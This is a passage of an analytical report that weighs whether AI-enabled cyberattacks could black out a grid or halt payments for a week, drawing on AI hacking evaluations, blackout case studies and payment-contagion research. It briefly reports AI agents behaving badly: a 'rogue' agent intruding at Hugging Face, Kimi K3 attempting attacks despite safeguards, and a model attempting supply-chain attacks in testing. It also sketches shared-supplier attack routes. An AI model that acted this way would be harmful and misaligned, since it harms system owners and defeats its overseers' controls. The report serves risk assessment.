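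The limited evidence on stealth supports the objection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of task. Average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85 to 100 per cent, but success at evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. The NCSC likewise found that the tools in use that autumn were "noisy" and easy to detect, though it warned that later ones might not be.

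Testers also disagree about how far the newest models can get against strong protection. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that a model can earn this rating by finding unknown flaws across hardened systems and developing working attacks on them without human help. AISI thought its Zero Energy results supported the rating. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be right if Irregular defined "fully hardened" more strictly than AISI did.

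Another part of the objection is that skill with office computers may not carry over to pumps, generators and switches. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, but AISI pointed out at the time that the model had got stuck among the range's office computers, so the failure was weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial ones. A newer version of the same model finished the range a month later. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that industrial systems used to be protected partly by their obscurity, because very few people understood them and attackers rarely did. An attacker can now get that knowledge from an AI agent, so weaker groups can attempt what only the leading states could do before.

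The usual reply to the whole objection is that AI models keep getting better at attacks. In April AISI could not say whether any model could attack a well-defended system, and by December two models had beaten a network that AISI had spent five months hardening. Anyone who had relied in April on a particular weakness lasting through the year would have been wrong more than once. This trend is a good reply to claims that AI cannot do something, but a weaker one to the point about defenders. AISI has yet to publish results from a test range where people or AI systems respond to the attack, and tests without active defenders cannot show what would happen there. It would be unwise to assume that alert staff will still reliably stop AI-enabled attacks at the end of 2027, but no measurement yet shows that they won't.

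### Whether AI helps defenders more

The ability to find software flaws is as useful for repairing them as for attacking them, and developers can give defenders access first. Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public but let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws, as Walsh (2026) describes in *Why the world’s banks are so worried about Anthropic’s latest AI model*. These were about a dozen partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations, including some American banks. Anthropic set aside $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in grants. The model had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, in every major operating system and web browser.

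Repairs followed, and by November large software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks on such flaws. This is the best evidence that defenders were ahead at that point. It is consistent with the "marked rise" that the NCSC announced three weeks later, because those attackers were mostly using old weaknesses that their victims should already have dealt with.

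AI can also help defenders inside their own networks. AISI spent two weeks using several advanced models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, and fixed several real problems. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre described a similar trial of its own in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion by OpenAI's agent largely with its own AI, according to *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026).

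Restricting a model only delays attackers, however, and perhaps not for long. Walsh mentions a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic was investigating the report. Even without leaks, other developers catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. Even with its safeguards in place, Kimi K3 attempted attacks in the joint British and American test.

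OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model should match it between about March and June 2027, well inside the forecast window. This estimate could be wrong, because AISI made its comparison before any open-weight model had matched the sudden improvement of April 2026, and it said the gap might change. Still, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts only three months after Mythos Preview first finished it, in three of ten. This suggests that open-weight models were not falling far behind.

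How much those months help depends on how quickly owners can fix their machines. AI shortens the time it takes to find a flaw and write a fix, but does little to speed up installing it. A phone can update itself overnight, but an electricity or water company may have to stop equipment that is hard to stop and test the fix on decades-old machinery, with a small staff and budget. Sabin notes that even testing can interrupt service, and that industrial systems are so sensitive that a failed attack can disrupt them. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, said the flaws behind the summer's attacks on American water systems had been known for years. He spoke of forty or fifty years of accumulated "technical debt", meaning maintenance that owners had put off and equipment that its makers no longer supported.

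The many new repairs may even leave such owners worse off for a while. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and an owner who needs a year to install it is exposed for that year to anyone with a capable model. Walsh points out that banks are in a similar position where they depend on decades-old systems.

Chismon of the NCSC gave another reason why attackers benefit sooner. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it has worked, and AI does well at tasks of that kind. A defender often cannot tell whether an action has prevented anything, and has to take it on the live system, where a mistake can itself cause an outage. A person therefore has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it. He concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", at least for now. He did not think the situation was hopeless, and the NCSC says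 that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.

The British government is building a system of defensive agents, called Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in public networks and national infrastructure. Its designers have not yet worked out how to let such agents act safely on their own. Ryan Whelan, who heads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, said in August 2026 that groups of AI agents able to defend a network by themselves might be more than a year away. He expected attackers to have the equivalent first, because they don't care what they break.

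## Whether a cyberattack could cut power to a large area

Hackers have cut off people's electricity at least twice, in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and the larger of those power cuts was over within hours. A later case, in Caracas in January 2026, is still disputed. None of these was large enough to call a "massive brownout". Accidents have caused much larger outages. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity within two minutes, and no attacker was involved. A grid can therefore fail on the scale Hinton described, but it is harder to say whether someone could cause such a failure deliberately.

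### From dim lights to a dead grid

"Brownout" can mean a partial loss of supply or a drop in voltage that dims lights. Hinton probably meant the first, since few people would call dimming a disaster.

Grid operators ration power when they cannot meet demand. They disconnect some districts, often in turns, to keep the others supplied, as operators in Texas did for days in February 2021. A local blackout leaves one town or district without power while the surrounding grid keeps running. When a whole grid collapses, every power station disconnects, and engineers have to restart the system from a complete shutdown.

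An attacker could black out a town by controlling the equipment that serves it. To cause days of rationing, the attacker would have to keep many power stations or lines out of action for that long. A collapse would require a shock too large for the grid's automatic defences, but it would then spread without further help from the attacker.

The closest precedent for a massive brownout is probably an accident in November 2006. A German operator switched off a power line across a river so that a cruise ship could pass under it. Other lines overloaded, and more than 15 million customers in western Europe lost power for about two hours. The rest of the continent's grid kept working.

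### Why grids fail so quickly

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must produce what customers are using at that moment. Europe's large generators turn in step, at a speed that makes the current alternate 50 times a second. If one power station suddenly stops, energy from the spinning rotors of the others makes up the difference for the first few seconds. This slows the rotors, so the frequency falls. Some stations stand ready to raise their output when this happens. If they cannot raise it enough, automatic switches disconnect blocks of customers (*load shedding*) until demand matches supply again.

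Voltage, which is roughly like the pressure in a water pipe, also has to stay within limits. It varies from place to place, whereas frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid. Janusz Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that operators have to correct voltage locally because they use *reactive power*, which is hard to send over long distances. Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and devices such as coils without doing useful work. Devices that absorb it lower the voltage. A power line carrying little current can produce more reactive power than it absorbs, so voltage tends to rise on a lightly used grid.

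Protection devices measure the current, voltage and frequency at each important piece of equipment, and disconnect it if a reading leaves the safe range. This keeps generators and transformers from being destroyed, but the grid loses them when it is already in trouble. In September 2003, a line carrying power from Switzerland to Italy arced to a tree, and its protection devices disconnected it. Its current moved to other lines and overloaded them. About 56 million people lost power, some for 12 hours.

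Operators try to run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any one component, a rule known as N-1. If they succeed, an attack on one power station should not cause a power cut. An attacker would have to disable several components at nearly the same time, or strike when the grid is weaker than its operators realise.

### The Iberian blackout

Spain's grid was in that weakened state on 28 April 2025, when about 55 million people lost power. According to the Government of Spain (2025), more than 75 people examined the systems of the grid operator, the control centres and the power stations, and found no evidence of a cyberattack. They did find security weaknesses that might expose networks to a future attack. Damian Cortinas, who chairs the board of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, said that ENTSO-E had also found nothing that pointed to an attack, The Sun (Malaysia)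 reported.

Wind and solar plants were generating about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity that day, most of it in the south-west. Ten conventional power stations were running to control the voltage, fewer than usual. Wind and solar plants could have helped, as they do in Portugal, but Spanish rules did not yet allow it.

Shortly after noon, power and voltage on the grid began to swing. Investigators traced the first swing to the controls of a single wind or solar plant. The second was a familiar type, in which Iberian generators swing against those of eastern Europe. Operators calmed both with standard measures, such as reconnecting spare lines and reducing exports to France. These measures also reduced the current on each line, and the voltage rose.

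At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts (MW) of generation. The plants behind it had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss pushed the voltage higher still. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected around Badajoz, and one second after that 928 MW disconnected across five provinces, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Thirteen seconds later the mainland grid had collapsed. The three losses totalled 2,010 MW, about 8 per cent of Spain's demand at the time, which Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) puts at 25,638 MW.

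Load shedding could not stop this because engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, and the problem was excess voltage. Disconnecting customers further reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage even more, although Bialek notes that the grid would have collapsed anyway. Human operators were too slow because they had to connect the large coils that could absorb reactive power by hand, and about 42 per cent of Spain's coil capacity was still disconnected at 12:32.

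*Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) divides the collapse into two stages. The first losses came from a voltage problem that stayed largely within Iberia. Falling frequency caused the later losses, and that disturbance was measurable across the continent. Protection devices on the lines to France then disconnected Iberia, and almost everyone else in Europe kept their power. These devices are one reason to doubt that any single attack could cut power to a whole continent.

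The loss of plants supplying less than a tenth of demand blacked out two countries, even though planners had judged the grid secure under N-1. That might encourage an attacker, but the same losses might well have caused no blackout on another day. ENTSO-E found that several weaknesses had coincided and that there was no single cause. Its 49 experts took ten months to reach this conclusion and never established why most of the plants in the third group disconnected. An outsider with less information probably could not have planned the blackout.

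### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. Some, mainly hydroelectric ones, can start without outside power, which engineers call a *black start*. Engineers use one of these, or a line from a neighbouring country, to power a small separate network called an island. They then add power stations and customers in steps, because adding too much of either would upset the balance between supply and demand and shut the island down again. Once the islands are large and steady enough, engineers join them together.

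According to the Government of Spain's technical report, power from France reached the Basque Country 11 minutes after the collapse, and the first customers had electricity again at 13:07. An isolated section of the grid in the south, which relied on power from Morocco, failed at 14:34 and had to be restarted. The report shows nearly half of demand restored by 22:30 and 99.95 per cent by seven the next morning. When the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, spoke to the country that night, some regions had recovered up to 97 per cent of their supply and others less than 15 per cent, according to the Government of Spain's *Declaración del Presidente del Gobierno tras la segunda reunión* (2025). Portugal recovered faster, and about 6.2 million of its 6.5 million households had power by midnight, as The Brussels Times' *Blackout* reported.

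Spain could restore power overnight largely because most of its equipment was undamaged. Its engineers also had computers they could trust and neighbouring countries with spare power. After an attack, engineers might have to check every control system before relying on it, while the intruder might still have access. Large equipment that an attacker had destroyed could take far longer to replace. About half a day is a fair guess for the length of an outage if the attack only switches equipment off, but it could last longer.

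### What known attacks have done

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) calls this the first publicly acknowledged power outage from a cyberattack. The outage lasted between one and six hours, according to lecture notes from LMU (2026), a university in Munich. Staff restored the supply by switching to manual operation, though CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* adds that the companies then had to work under constraints.

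Few cyberattacks have been attributed more firmly than this one. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia's security services almost immediately, according to a joint investigation by E-ISAC and SANS. Researchers later attributed the attack to Sandworm, a Russian state group. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and others, including a second attack in Ukraine in December 2016 that cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

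The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 hit many more sites but left no customers without power. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from the national computer emergency team, lists more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The grid operator lost contact with the wind and solar farms and could no longer control them remotely, but they kept generating power. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attackers' destructive program. A loss of heat could have been dangerous because Poland was having snowstorms and freezing weather.

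In a separate incident that month, attackers shut down a steam turbine at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The plant's staff responded quickly, and nobody lost heating. CERT Polska disclosed the incident only in August, in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Of all the Polish incidents, this one came closest to what Hinton fears, because the attackers stopped a machine that was generating electricity.

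CERT Polska attributed the December attacks to a group that The Hacker News (2026) links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to Sandworm, another Russian group. The disagreement is about which Russian agency was responsible, and it hardly affects Hinton's forecast.

The blackout in Caracas is harder to judge. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, there on 3 January 2026, and Donald Trump said "a certain expertise" had turned off most of the city's lights. Unnamed officials then told the New York Times that a cyber operation had cut the power. According to Goodin's (2026) summary of their account, most residents lost power for only a few minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the military base had none for three days.

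The United States has all but claimed responsibility for the Caracas power cut, but the method is in doubt. Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, describes videos and photographs of serious physical damage at three or more substations. Such damage would explain a three-day power cut more easily than a cyberattack would. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, said the United States was technically able to cause such an outage by cyberattack, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. But *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence institute RUSI, finds "fundamental ambiguity" about what the cyber part achieved.

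Even if the officials were right, the Caracas blackout is a poor guide to what criminals or an AI agent could do. The attacker was one of the world's most capable military powers and acted after months of build-up. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) also describes Venezuela's electrical infrastructure as "exceptionally fragile". The security company Truesec concludes more generally that in modern war a cyberattack is one part of a larger operation, alongside missiles and special forces.

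### Ukraine and Iberia in person-hours

One way to compare power cuts is to multiply the number of people affected by the hours they spent without power. The Ukrainian figure counts customers, mostly households, so the calculation has to assume a number of people per customer. It also needs an average duration, and the midpoint of one and six hours is adequate.

For Iberia, the Spanish timetable gives a better average. The share of demand still missing was 92 per cent at 16:30, 52 per cent at 22:30 and 8 per cent at 05:00 the next morning. Adding up the missing share over the period gives about 10 hours. This treats a share of demand as a share of people. It also assumes that Portugal recovered as slowly as Spain, which slightly exaggerates the total.

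| | Ukraine, 2015 | Iberia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported number | 225,000 customers | 55 million people |
| People per customer | 2.5 (assumed) | Not needed |
| People affected | About 560,000 | 55 million |
| Average time without power | 3.5 hours (assumed) | About 10 hours |
| Person-hours | About 2 million | About 550 million |

The Iberian blackout was therefore about 280 times as large. The ratio would be about 160 if every Ukrainian customer had been without power for the full six hours, and nearly 1,000 if for only one hour. Iberia is a demanding comparison because Hinton spoke of a brownout and this was a total collapse. The European accident of 2006 caused about 75 million person-hours of lost power, again assuming 2.5 people per customer, which is still nearly 40 times the Ukrainian figure.

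These ratios compare the harm done and are a poor guide to how much more work a larger attack would take. The attackers in Ukraine switched off local supplies, but the national grid kept running. In Iberia, the first three losses amounted to 8 per cent of demand, and the failure then spread on its own. An attacker who managed to start a cascade like that would not need to do 280 times as much as the attackers of 2015.

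### Obstacles, and ways around them

Electricity companies own equipment of many makes and ages, so a technique that works at one may fail at another. In Ukraine, the intruders were inside the companies' systems for months before they acted, eWeek reported. The attack in Poland weakens the argument that these obstacles make a widespread attack difficult, because the attackers disrupted more than 30 sites in one day with a partly automated plan. But it also suggests that damaging many sites is easier than cutting the power, since the attackers evidently either did not know how to cause an outage from that damage or did not manage to.

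Companies also try to keep operational technology separate from their office networks. At the Monterrey water utility, a login page was enough to stop Claude. But such barriers only work if they are set up correctly. At the smaller Polish plant, a configuration mistake helped the attackers reach the turbine's controls. CERT Polska found that the mistake was common in Poland and believes it is widespread in other countries too.

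Manual operation helps utilities restore power after an attack, but it is a poor defence while the attack is under way. Ukrainian staff could go to the substations and work the switches themselves, which is why the power was back the same day. In Spain, manual control of the coils contributed to the blackout because the grid collapsed faster than a person could diagnose a fault. Utilities that keep trained staff and hand-operated switches can expect shorter power cuts, but not necessarily fewer.

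Wind and solar plants may make a large attack easier. They feed the grid through inverters, software-controlled devices that convert their output into the right kind of alternating current. Many plants have no staff on site, so their owners manage them remotely. Bialek says that engineers understand single inverters well but do not yet understand how thousands of them behave together. He is writing about accidents, and he blames Spain's voltage control, not renewable energy itself. But if one plant's controls could set a grid swinging by mistake, hostile control of many plants is a serious concern.

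A shared supplier could provide that control. Different utilities may buy inverters or remote-management services from the same few companies, so a flaw in one company's product would exist at hundreds of sites. The Spanish investigators approached inverter makers that account for a significant part of the country's renewable market. An attack through a shared supplier is the most plausible route from a single break-in to a regional power cut, and the N-1 rule would not prevent it because the rule covers the loss of one component at a time. However, nobody has publicly shown that the attackers used this route in any of the cases above.

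Some attackers may already have the access they need. CERT Polska found that the attackers had been inside the large heating plant's computer systems for a long time and had stolen sensitive information about its operation. The July 2026 break-ins at energy companies may have given other attackers similar access. Until now, the groups most able to attack a grid have mostly been states. Outside a conflict, states have strong reasons for restraint and may never use such access, because cutting off another country's electricity could start a war. Criminals and extremists have fewer reasons for restraint but much less skill.

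Booz Allen's laboratory test suggests that AI could narrow that gap in skill, but the test used some industrial machines rather than a whole grid. To plan a collapse, an attacker would need to know which lines and power stations are in service at a particular hour and how close they are to their limits. No manual contains that information, and even with the operators' own records, ENTSO-E's experts could not explain everything that happened. An attacker without a plan might disconnect as much as possible and hope that the grid is weak that day. AI therefore seems likely to make local blackouts, including several at once, considerably easier to cause. It probably helps less with a deliberate collapse, which would depend largely on luck.

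Grid operators are fixing the weaknesses that the Iberian blackout exposed. In October 2025 Spain began to authorise renewable plants to control voltage. Portugal decided to equip at least two more power stations for a black start. ENTSO-E recommended better protection settings and automatic defences that can cope with fast changes in voltage, and its *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that the technology for these recommendations already exists. Such measures help against attackers as well as accidents, because a sudden loss of generation has the same effect on a grid whatever its cause. They will take time, some countries will be slower than others, and Bialek warns that people should not be surprised to "hear about another blackout soon".

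The easiest targets are grids that already fail often. Cuba had three nationwide blackouts in the second half of 2024 and two major outages in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. One of these began with a breakdown at a single substation and cut off around 10 million people. An attack no more sophisticated than those in Ukraine might be enough to cause a national blackout on a grid in that condition. Such an attack would also be unusually hard to prove where blackouts are common and officials have a motive to blame an enemy. When all 24 of Venezuela's states lost at least some of their power in 2024, Maduro's government blamed "electrical sabotage", as ABC News' *Major power outage hits Venezuela's capital, with Maduro government blaming 'sabotage'* reported. Outsiders would want strong technical evidence before accepting that an attacker was responsible, let alone one who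 relied on AI.

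## What it would take to stop the financial system for a week

Cyberattacks have kept single banks from working normally for a week or more. When systems shared by many banks have failed, engineers have usually restored them within hours or days. No cyberattack is known to have stopped a whole country's payments for a week. Whether Hinton's second example has a precedent therefore depends on what he meant by "the financial system".

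### The parts that could fail

When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal sends a request through a payment processor and a card network to the customer's bank, which checks the account and approves the purchase within seconds. The shop's bank receives the money later, after the banks work out what they owe one another and pay it, usually through accounts at the central bank. Purchases, transfers and wages are *retail payments*, and the final transfer of money between banks is *wholesale settlement*.

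| What fails | What people would notice | What would still work at first |
|---|---|---|
| One bank | Its customers cannot see or move their money | All other banks, and cash |
| Retail payments | Cards or transfers fail at many banks | Cash, and payments between banks |
| Wholesale settlement | Little on the first day, then late wages and pensions | Card purchases and cash machines |
| Markets | Investors cannot buy or sell | Nearly all everyday payments |
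| A shared technology supplier | Any of the above, at several banks at once | Banks that use other suppliers |

Most people would lose access to their money only if cards, transfers and cash withdrawals all failed at most of a country's large banks. An attack on one bank would not cause this, and a customer with accounts at three banks, as Hinton has, could use the other two. An attack on a supplier could cause it if enough of the large banks depended on that supplier.

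A settlement failure would affect the public more slowly. Banks could go on approving purchases, but the unpaid money that other banks owed them would keep growing. Alistair Milne, a professor at Loughborough Business School, said in Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) that risk managers would have to decide whether to credit customers' accounts, trusting that the money would eventually arrive. After a few days some banks would probably refuse to do so.

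Governments can also order banks to close. Greece did so for three weeks in 2015, during its debt crisis, and limited cash withdrawals to 60 euros a day, although the banks' computers were working. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) suggests that a cyberattack might require a similar "bank holiday" to allow time for repairs. This may be the most plausible route to a week-long national outage. After a technical failure of two or three days, the authorities could order a longer closure as a precaution.

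A worldwide outage is much less plausible. Countries run their own settlement systems and often several retail ones, with different software and staff. An attacker would need a flaw in something banks everywhere use, and would have to exploit it in many countries before anyone could install a fix.

### Past outages

| Outage | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| US share trading, September 2001 | Four trading days | All American stock exchanges |
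| TSB, April 2018 | Weeks of serious problems, normal service only by December | One British bank with 5.2 million customers |
| Euro settlement, October 2020 | About 11 hours | The eurozone |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Hours to several days | About 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide |
| Euro settlement, February 2025 | About 10 hours | The eurozone |
| Bank Sepah, June 2025 | Three days without basic card service, at least 12 without most online banking | One large Iranian bank |
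| Four Iranian banks, June 2026 | A day or more | Customers of all four |
| A Wyoming bank, September 2026 | At least a week | One bank with eight offices |

The American stock exchanges closed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and reopened on the 17th. Some banks in lower Manhattan lost buildings and communications, and payments between banks became badly disorganised. But cards and bank accounts still worked elsewhere in the country, so most people would not call this a shutdown of the financial system.

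TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system over a weekend, and up to 1.9 million people then could not get into their accounts online, though no attacker was involved. British regulators, who later fined the bank, found that it took about eight months to return to normal. CrowdStrike, a security company, caused the 2024 failure by sending out a faulty update. It withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, notes that the failure locked out customers of payroll companies and delayed some people's wages.

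The euro outage of February 2025 came closest to a failure of the whole system. According to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by the EU markets regulator ESMA, defective hardware stopped securities settlement at 08:07. T2, the main system for payments between banks, stopped at 10:15. Staff opened an emergency channel but had to enter each payment by hand, and they got a few dozen through on a day when the two systems would normally have handled hundreds of thousands. Settlement resumed at six in the evening.

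Reuters' *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system* (2025) reported that night that ordinary customers had not felt the interruption, but the next day more than 15,000 Greeks, mostly elderly and poor, received their welfare payments late, and many Austrians received their salaries and pensions late. According to Reuters, another day of outage could have delayed payments to millions, because many public workers and pensioners were due to be paid that day. A settlement failure might therefore become a national problem after only two days if it happened at the wrong time of the month.

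The attack on Bank Sepah is the best evidence that a large bank can be down for a week. Predatory Sparrow, a pro-Israel hacking group, claimed responsibility for the attack, which happened during the war between Israel and Iran. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, relayed Iranian reports that the attack had closed branches, delayed some government employees' salaries and perhaps disrupted petrol stations, but it could not confirm them. Iran International, a London-based channel critical of the Iranian government, reported that the bank restored basic card service on 20 June, three days after the attack, by rebuilding its systems from partial offline backups. It also reported that nine days later the bank's online banking and cash machines were still mostly out of action. Pasargad, another bank hackers had hit, was in a similar state, but most Iranian banks kept working.

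The attack of June 2026 hit more banks but did less lasting damage. It struck communications equipment shared by four major Iranian banks, including Bank Melli. Technicians caused some of the disruption by taking measures to protect the equipment. Iran Daily's *Cyberattack-hit services at four Iranian banks being restored* reported the next day that officials had dealt with the problems at two of the banks and expected Melli's cards to work again that evening. Iran Daily belongs to the state news agency, so its report may have been optimistic. Even so, the contrast with Sepah suggests that how long an outage lasts depends less on how many banks an attack reaches than on whether it destroys their data.

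Even a week "offline" may be less serious than it sounds. The Wyoming bank's website was down, and nobody could say when it would return. But seven of the bank's eight offices were open, and customers could spend up to $1,000 a day with their debit cards, according to *Wyoming bank has been offline a week due to cyber incident* (Pape, 2026).

### What a power cut does to payments

Card terminals, cash machines and home internet connections stop working in a power cut unless they have batteries. Mobile phone masts often have batteries, but these run out within hours. The data centres where banks keep account records have diesel generators and can usually run for days. So the records survive and banks can still pay one another, but customers cannot reach their accounts. During the Iberian blackout, many shops could accept only cash, and people without any could not buy food.

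Few countries have a digital alternative. OMFIF, a research group for central banks, and the banknote company Giesecke+Devrient published a survey of 25 central banks in December 2026. Tronco reports that in 92 per cent of cases, offline payments were unavailable or existed only in limited or proprietary forms. In 2024, staff at the US Federal Reserve found no fully offline digital payment system in use anywhere. Such systems are hard to build because an offline device cannot easily tell whether the customer has already spent the same money elsewhere.

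Payments should recover soon after the electricity does, because the records are intact. A power cut could therefore stop payments across a region for a day, but it would have to last about a week, or outlast the generators' fuel, to cause a week-long financial outage. This is another reason to doubt the chain of events in Landymore's account of the interview.

### How one bank's failure spreads

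Banks depend on incoming payments to make their own. Suppose banks A, B and C each hold 20 at the central bank. A owes B 100, B owes C 100, and C owes A 100. They have only 60 between them, but they can use the same money more than once. A pays B 20, B pays C 40, C pays A 60, and so on until the banks have paid all 300 and each has 20 again.

Suppose an attack leaves A able to receive money but not send it. B pays C its 20. C then has 40 and pays it to A. A now holds all 60, and payments stop at 60 of the 300. B and C have no money left to send, even though nobody has stolen anything and their computers still work.

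| Situation | Paid, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| All three banks can send | 300 |
| A can receive but not send | 60 |
| A cannot send, and B is worried and keeps its 20 | 20 |
| A cannot send, and the central bank lends B 80 | 200 |

With the loan, B can pay C in full, and C can pay A in full. Only the 100 that A owes B remains unpaid, because A's computers still can't send it. If the same debts fell due every day and A stayed offline, B would have to borrow another 100 each day and would owe the central bank 480 by the fifth day.

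Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, applied this idea to real payments. They used 2018 records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for payments between banks, which carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day. The five most active banks sent nearly half of that. For each day of the year, the economists removed every payment that one of these five had sent and recalculated how much money the other banks would have had that evening. They counted a bank as *impaired* if its balance fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days, well outside its normal range.

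On average, losing one top-five bank impaired only 6 per cent of the other banks, but these held 38 per cent of bank assets. The share of assets is much higher because the largest banks mostly pay one another. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) estimated 31 per cent of the network when they published the study in an academic journal. An attacker who chose one of the busy days that recur every year would increase the effect by about 11 per cent, and one who somehow knew the worst possible day would increase it by about 63 per cent.

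The economists also examined the case in which worried banks hold on to their money, as B does in the third row of the table above. This barely changed the number of impaired banks, but the payments that did not happen could total more than two and a half times the country's daily economic output. An attack on a technology supplier shared by several large and medium-sized banks impaired an average of 60 per cent of banks, weighted by assets.

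Lengthening the outage from one day to five raised the amount banks would need to get back to the impairment threshold from $122 billion to about $1 trillion. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, repeated the exercise with 2020 data and found an increase from $160 billion to roughly $1.5 trillion. They also found that an attack in the weeks when the pandemic was unsettling markets would have had about 50 per cent more impact than at other times that year.

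An impaired bank has unusually little money in its account at the central bank, but it has not necessarily failed or turned customers away. The economists also assumed that the attacked bank could send no payments for the whole day, that other banks kept paying as normal in the main scenario, and that the authorities did nothing. The study is good evidence that trouble at one large bank would spread to others within a day, but it does not estimate how many people would lose access to their money.

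A real attack on a shared supplier did much less damage. Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, studied an incident lasting several days at a company that provided core services to American banks. They did not name the company or give the dates. On the worst day, the value of payments its customers sent through Fedwire fell by 46 per cent relative to other banks, but the attack disrupted only 0.32 per cent of all Fedwire payments that day.

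There were two main reasons for this. The largest banks send payments to Fedwire directly, so the supplier's failure did not stop them. The supplier's customers switched to slower manual methods, and if they had not, the figure would have been 0.7 per cent. The Federal Reserve helped by keeping Fedwire open into the evening and by lending to smaller banks that had run short. In the published version, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) add that large banks coped better than small ones.

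The incident shows that the assumption of a complete stop is too pessimistic for a supplier of that kind. It is less reassuring about an attack on one of the five largest banks. Manual methods work for a few large payments, but the euro outage showed that they cannot replace a system that handles hundreds of thousands a day.

### Lloyd's estimate of the cost

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated how much economic output would be lost if a cyberattack on a major payments system disrupted business around the world (Lloyd's, 2023). Their central estimate is $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. That total is an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by likelihood. The mildest would cost $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion.

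The three versions have probabilities of 3.32, 0.50 and 0.12 per cent, or 3.94 per cent in total. Multiplying the average loss by this total gives an expected loss of about $140 billion. Lloyd's says these are chances over five years, but it also calls them 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events, which would fit annual chances better. The total chance over fourteen months would be about 0.9 per cent if the figures cover five years and about 4.6 per cent if they are annual.

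Neither number is the probability of Hinton's event, because Lloyd's did not specify in its announcement how long payments would stop. The estimate also predates the hacking abilities that AI models acquired in 2026. More than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums pass through the Lloyd's market, so its members gain when companies worry about such attacks. The loss estimate is best taken as a sign that a serious payments failure could cost trillions, mainly in lost business.

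### Why most outages end within days

Banks and settlement systems keep backup sites, often in another region, that receive a copy of each transaction. If a fire or power cut stops the main site, staff can move the work to the backup. They eventually did this in February 2025, and the move took about an hour and a quarter once they had found the fault.

Official standards also call for fast recovery. Under the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which central banks and securities regulators agreed in 2012, important systems should be able to resume within two hours and finish the day's settlement by evening. Systems can miss these goals, as both long euro outages showed. In October 2020 T2's predecessor could not fully settle payments for around 11 hours, according to Central Banking's *Eurozone's RTGS system suffers major outage*, which is well over the two-hour target but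 far less than a week. Its backup would not start, as Finextra's *Target2 experiences total system failure, Sepa payments delayed* reported, so staff had to move operations to another region.

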